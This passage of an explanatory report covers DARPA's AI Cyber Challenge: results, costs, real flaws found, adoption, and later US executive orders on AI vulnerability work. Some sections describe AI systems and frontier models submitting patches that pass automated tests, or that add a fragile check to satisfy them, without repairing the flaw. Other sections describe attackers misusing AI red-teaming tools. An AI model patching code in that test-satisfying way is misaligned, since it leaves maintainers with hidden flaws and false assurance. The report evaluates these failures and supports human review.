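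OpenAI's results support both sides of the dual-use debate. They confirm the officials' claim that AI can examine code on a scale people cannot, and that it can propose repairs as well as find flaws. However, the work was defensive because of who ran it and what they did with the results. OpenAI could give the maintainers a head start because the model was unreleased, whereas an openly published system is available to attackers and defenders on the same day.

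For a time, the technology seemed to favour defence. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that one of its models was far better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. About a month later, the company reported that a newer model was much better at exploitation too, so defenders had little time to benefit from the difference.

The growing number of discovered vulnerabilities has put pressure on the people who fix them. According to Linux Pro Magazine's *2,000 Vulnerabilities per Linux Release*, the number found per kernel release rose from around 500 to nearly 2,000 by version 7.2. The magazine stresses that developers are finding more flaws, not creating more, and that some may have been there for years. The kernel has many paid developers, so it can handle more of this work than a small volunteer project can.

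On 3 November, Richard Horne, chief executive of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said that AI was enabling people to find and fix vulnerabilities "faster than ever", and that the Linux kernel project had patched more than a thousand in the previous month. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in exploitation, but Horne expected attacks to increase.

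Three weeks later, the agency reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, the attackers were using software built for red-teaming with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. Critics of open release worry about this kind of misuse. However, none of the six tools the NCSC named is an AIxCC finalist's system, and the agency said the tools gave attackers more speed and persistence at a lower cost, but no new capability.

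The attacks also relied on familiar weaknesses, such as forgotten access keys and unprotected connections between programs. The NCSC said organisations could have prevented nearly all of them with ordinary good practice. AIxCC systems repair errors in source code, so they would have done little about an exposed key. The November attacks are weak evidence against AI code repair, but they do count against Neuberger's broader hope that AI would put defence as a whole one step ahead.

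The NCSC does not expect that to happen soon. Its chief technology officer for architecture, David Chismon, thinks AI will probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* says that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. One likely reason is that an attacker can tolerate many failed attempts, while a defender who lets an unreliable system change a hospital's network may shut the hospital down. Repairing code before release avoids much of that danger because developers can test a patch and reject it before anyone depends on it.

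## What did the competition deliver, and what did later federal policy keep?

AIxCC produced seven systems, all now public, and the teams that built them have since found and fixed flaws in widely used software. Hospitals and utilities have used the technology much less. The Trump administration kept the idea of using AI to repair code but cancelled a pilot programme that Biden had tied to the competition.

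### The final of August 2025

Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, won the final. Trail of Bits, a New York security company, came second, and Theori, whose researchers work in the US and South Korea, came third.

Together, the seven systems found 54 planted flaws and patched 43 of them, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). The agency first put the number of planted flaws at 70, so early reports such as CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* gave success rates of 77% for finding flaws and 61% for patching them. The organisers later corrected the total to 63, which raised the rates to 86% and 68%. The rates at the semifinal a year earlier were 37% and 25%.

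Better technology explains only part of that improvement. The practice rounds and the looser rule for submitting patches probably helped too. The results also count a flaw as found if any of the seven systems found it, so a maintainer who ran a single system would have found fewer.

Many of the planted flaws were not especially hard to find. Zhang and colleagues tested them with fuzzing, an older method that feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it crashes. Fuzzing found 34 of the 63 without any AI. AI helped more when a flaw could be triggered only by input that followed strict rules, such as a valid PDF containing a particular kind of form. Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that fuzzing had missed.

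Reliability decided the ranking more than technical skill did. Team Atlanta scored nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits, mainly because its system kept working for all six days. The systems from Trail of Bits and Theori stalled partway through, probably because about a terabyte of compiled Wireshark files filled their disks. Several Team Atlanta members co-wrote the analysis that reached this conclusion, but it gives their technical skill less credit for the win.

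### Speed and cost

The systems submitted a patch after 45 minutes on average, compared with two hours at the semifinal. These times cover only the automated part of the work. Jim O'Neill, then deputy secretary of Health and Human Services, said at the final that health care takes an average of 491 days to patch a vulnerability, against 60 to 90 days in most other industries. Hospitals run around the clock on old, specialised equipment, and writing patches faster does little to solve those problems.

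DARPA's figure of about $152 per task is easy to mistake for the cost per flaw. It is an average over successes, which Carney's ceremony slides, *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, define as any accepted proof, patch, verdict on a warning or bundle of linked findings. The teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes. Getting that many from 63 flaws would require a lot of repetition, and one system alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

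Dividing the same $359,000 by the 54 different flaws that the systems patched (43 planted and 11 real) gives about $6,600 per flaw. That is too high for any one system, because seven teams were paying to work on the same code, but $152 is probably too low for a finished repair. Neither figure includes the prizes or the two years of development. DARPA compared its $152 with bug bounties, which companies pay to people who report flaws, but bounties are for new findings, and many of the successes behind the average were not new.

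### How many real flaws?

The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA announced 18 of these at the final, 12 in Java programs and six in C. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, one of which maintainers had found and patched on their own. On the planted flaws, the systems did about equally well in both languages, so this result does not show that they were unable to repair C.

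Later counts are higher. The Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), a non-profit that organises security reviews, managed the reporting of the flaws to maintainers. Woeste's *Hack to the Future* reports that OSTIF's engineers reproduced 27 issues.

| Source | Real flaws | Patched by the systems | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DARPA | 18 | 11 | Flaws announced at the final |
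| Zhang and colleagues | 25 | 12 | Distinct flaws in the competition's records |
| Woeste | 27 | Not stated | Issues that engineers could reproduce |

The first count dates from the day of the ceremony, before anyone had finished checking the findings. The last count is the broadest because its 27 issues include some that turned out not to be security problems. The maintainers of Apache POI, a library for reading Office files, warn users to expect errors when it processes documents, so they do not treat such errors as vulnerabilities. Another issue was already known, and developers had fixed others before the reports arrived. Woeste concluded that bug-finding systems may need to check a project's documentation before reporting an issue.

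### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

A patch can stop a program from crashing without repairing it properly. Zhang and colleagues judged that about 16% of Team Atlanta's patches and 21% of Trail of Bits' were wrong, and these were among the more accurate systems. Theori's error rate was 68%, mostly because of a burst of bad submissions on one or two projects. Shellphish had no wrong patches, probably because it filtered them strictly before submitting.

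The researchers also tested two simpler tools on the planted flaws and had experts review the patches that passed every automated check. The experts rejected 38% of the patches from an August 2025 version of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and 46% of those from a basic patching agent. One patch to an image library prevented the crash but produced the wrong colours at the edges of pictures. Others limited how often a loop could run without fixing the mistake that made it endless. The extra checks in the better competition systems therefore seem to have helped, although a volunteer maintainer would still have to look out for one bad patch in every five or six.

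In work after the competition, members of Team Atlanta reviewed 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that between 20% and 40% were wrong despite passing all automated validation. Jeff Diecks of the Linux Foundation called this a failure "only catchable by manual review". Choosing among patches from several systems gave results at least as good as the best single system, but did not remove the need for human review.

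The most pessimistic evidence comes from 1Password, which sells password-management software. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet asked ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to patch six serious vulnerabilities disclosed between March and May 2026. Both models had low success rates. They often closed only some of the routes an attacker could take, or added a fragile check that satisfied the tests. The researchers concluded that highly automated repair was more likely to alter a program's behaviour, hide a flaw or add a new one than to fix the flaw it targeted.

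Six vulnerabilities are too few to support such a broad conclusion, and the researchers chose them partly because the correct repairs were complicated. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known attack and changed nothing else by mistake, and they relied heavily on the same two models to grade the results. The study is better evidence about difficult repairs than about typical ones. It does suggest that expert review was still necessary in mid-2026, even with stronger models.

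### From release to use

The White House promised in 2023 that winning code would be "put to use right away". DARPA met the easiest part of that promise, which was making the code available. Four teams published their systems on the day of the ceremony, and DARPA has since confirmed that all seven are available as open-source software.

The published code was not easy to use. Many of the systems depended on the competition's own infrastructure, and the finalists had run them on large cloud clusters with budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge, which a volunteer with one computer could not easily do. Team Atlanta's researchers responded with OSS-CRS, a framework that runs different systems through one standard interface, either locally or in the cloud, and can cap what each one spends.

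OpenSSF, the competition's adviser, now hosts OSS-CRS and FuzzingBrain, the fourth-placed team's system, and has accepted a third tool. It also set up a special interest group for the teams and outside developers to work together. OpenSSF and OSTIF plan to check reports and patches before they reach maintainers. This is sensible given the error rates, but it means that people will be involved in ordinary use, as they were not in the contest.

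DARPA and ARPA-H funded the first large attempt to use the systems outside the contest, using the $1.4 million they had added at the final. By the time the effort ended in March 2026, the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and the database engine SQLite, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The government paid out $830,000.

That is exactly $10,000 per vulnerability, which suggests a flat payment, although the outlet describes $10,000 as the maximum per project. The remaining $570,000 went unclaimed. Teams had to submit proposals and deal with each project's maintainers, so people's time may have limited claims more than the number of flaws left to find.

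The teams have kept finding vulnerabilities. According to Woeste, FuzzingBrain has found 62 in 26 projects, of which maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. Team Atlanta has found 25 in 16 projects, and maintainers have fixed nine. Some of these may be among the 83, so the totals cannot be added together. They are much smaller than the 948 Linux flaws that OpenAI reported in November 2026, but accepted repairs are a more useful measure than discoveries. Andrew Carney, the programme's manager, said on OpenSSF's podcast that some maintainers had committed fixes nearly identical to the ones the teams suggested.

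Use by critical infrastructure operators is much harder to find. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher at Theori, told Cybersecurity Dive that the company had signed agreements with "fewer than five" infrastructure organisations. Some operators did not understand how the technology would work on their systems, some thought their own security staff were enough, and some wanted it but could not get permission.

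The best example is Trail of Bits' work with the Department of Health and Human Services to find flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown, the company's principal security engineer, said the project had fixed many of them. But the company built an entirely new system for this work, because the software in such devices usually comes in compiled form and AIxCC had dealt with source code. The project owes something to the competition's people and contacts, but it did not use the winning code.

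No named hospital, utility or federal agency has been documented running a finalist's system on its own software. Carney answers that infrastructure suppliers build open-source packages into their products, so they benefit from repairs to those packages even if they never deal with the teams. The competition was supposed to work this way, and Carney is probably right about the repairs that suppliers pass on to their customers.

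### A pilot for the energy sector

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110, Biden's main order on AI, on 20 January 2025, while the teams were preparing for the final. Three days later, in an order reproduced by CustomsMobile, he gave his advisers 180 days to write an AI Action Plan. The repeal had little direct effect on AIxCC, which was older than Biden's order, and the deadlines for that order's two vulnerability pilots had passed in 2024.

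On 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144 on cybersecurity. Section 6(a) required the secretary of energy to launch, within 180 days of the completion of AIxCC, a pilot on using AI to defend the energy sector (Federal Register, 2025). The director of DARPA and the Department of Homeland Security were to help coordinate it.

If completion meant the ceremony of 8 August 2025, the pilot was due by 4 February 2026. It could have covered finding vulnerabilities, managing patches automatically and spotting suspicious activity, including on the systems that control industrial equipment. The timing and DARPA's involvement make it likely that officials wanted the pilot to build on the finalists' systems, although Biden did not require the department to use them. Using them would have given the technology a government customer in a sector where the teams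 later struggled to find private ones.

Trump removed the pilot with Executive Order 14306 on 6 June 2025, two months before the final. The order, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (2025), replaces Biden's whole section on AI and drops its reference to AIxCC. It keeps, almost word for word, Biden's statement that AI could transform cyber defence by finding vulnerabilities quickly.

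| Biden's Order 14144 | After Trump's Order 14306 |
|---|---|
| An energy-sector AI pilot, timed to AIxCC | Removed |
| A Pentagon programme to use advanced AI for cyber defence | Removed |
| Priority research on AI and security, including the security of AI-generated code | Removed |
| Funding for new cyber defence datasets, and wider access to existing ones | Only the access remains |
| Tracking of vulnerabilities in AI software | Kept, with a new deadline |

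Trump did not explain why he cut the pilot. AIxCC does not seem to have been singled out, since the same order removed many of Biden's other instructions, including a whole section on digital identity and fraud. Trump's officials continued to support the competition. DARPA's director, Stephen Winchell, and O'Neill both spoke at the final, and ARPA-H's acting director, Jason Roos, said his agency was committed to helping the teams put their technology to use.

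### Order 14409 and the clearinghouse

A year later, Trump gave AI a much larger role in federal vulnerability work. Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June 2026, gave the Treasury 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with help from the National Security Agency (NSA), CISA and the national cyber director. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the clearinghouse is meant to stop organisations from duplicating each other's scans, confirm that flaws are real, decide which to fix first and coordinate patch distribution. AI companies and infrastructure operators take part voluntarily.

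The order doesn't mention DARPA or AIxCC, but its goals overlap with the competition's. They go further in one respect, because the clearinghouse is also supposed to help get finished patches to the people who need them. Trump also told CISA to make security tools easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, the kinds of organisation the teams had found hard to reach.

The order's approach to access differs from AIxCC's open release. AI companies can voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. This gives selected defenders a head start but leaves out volunteer maintainers who aren't among them.

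Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reported that an earlier, stricter draft called for 90 days of access, and that the White House abandoned it after companies complained of overregulation. The final order also rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence for new models.

The White House launched the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on 14 July, 12 days after the deadline. SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) reported that it mainly coordinates and does not order companies to fix flaws. The administration had not explained which agency would run it from day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would work with CISA's existing programmes. Protecting the data matters because a collection of confirmed but unpatched flaws would be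 very valuable to an attacker.

A month later, experts interviewed for *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026) said the government's promises were overblown, although Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first. It is unclear how many flaws the clearinghouse had confirmed or how many patches it had helped distribute by December 2026.

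The order's policy background is also more recent than AIxCC. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* links the order's approach to the AI Action Plan of July 2025 and the National Cyber Strategy of March 2026. The themes it identifies as shared are broad, such as AI as a national security capability and a field of competition between countries, and none is specific to AIxCC. AIxCC may have helped persuade officials that AI could find and repair flaws at scale, but by June 2026 they had more recent reasons to believe it, since Anthropic had already declined to release Claude Mythos Preview publicly because of what the model could do.
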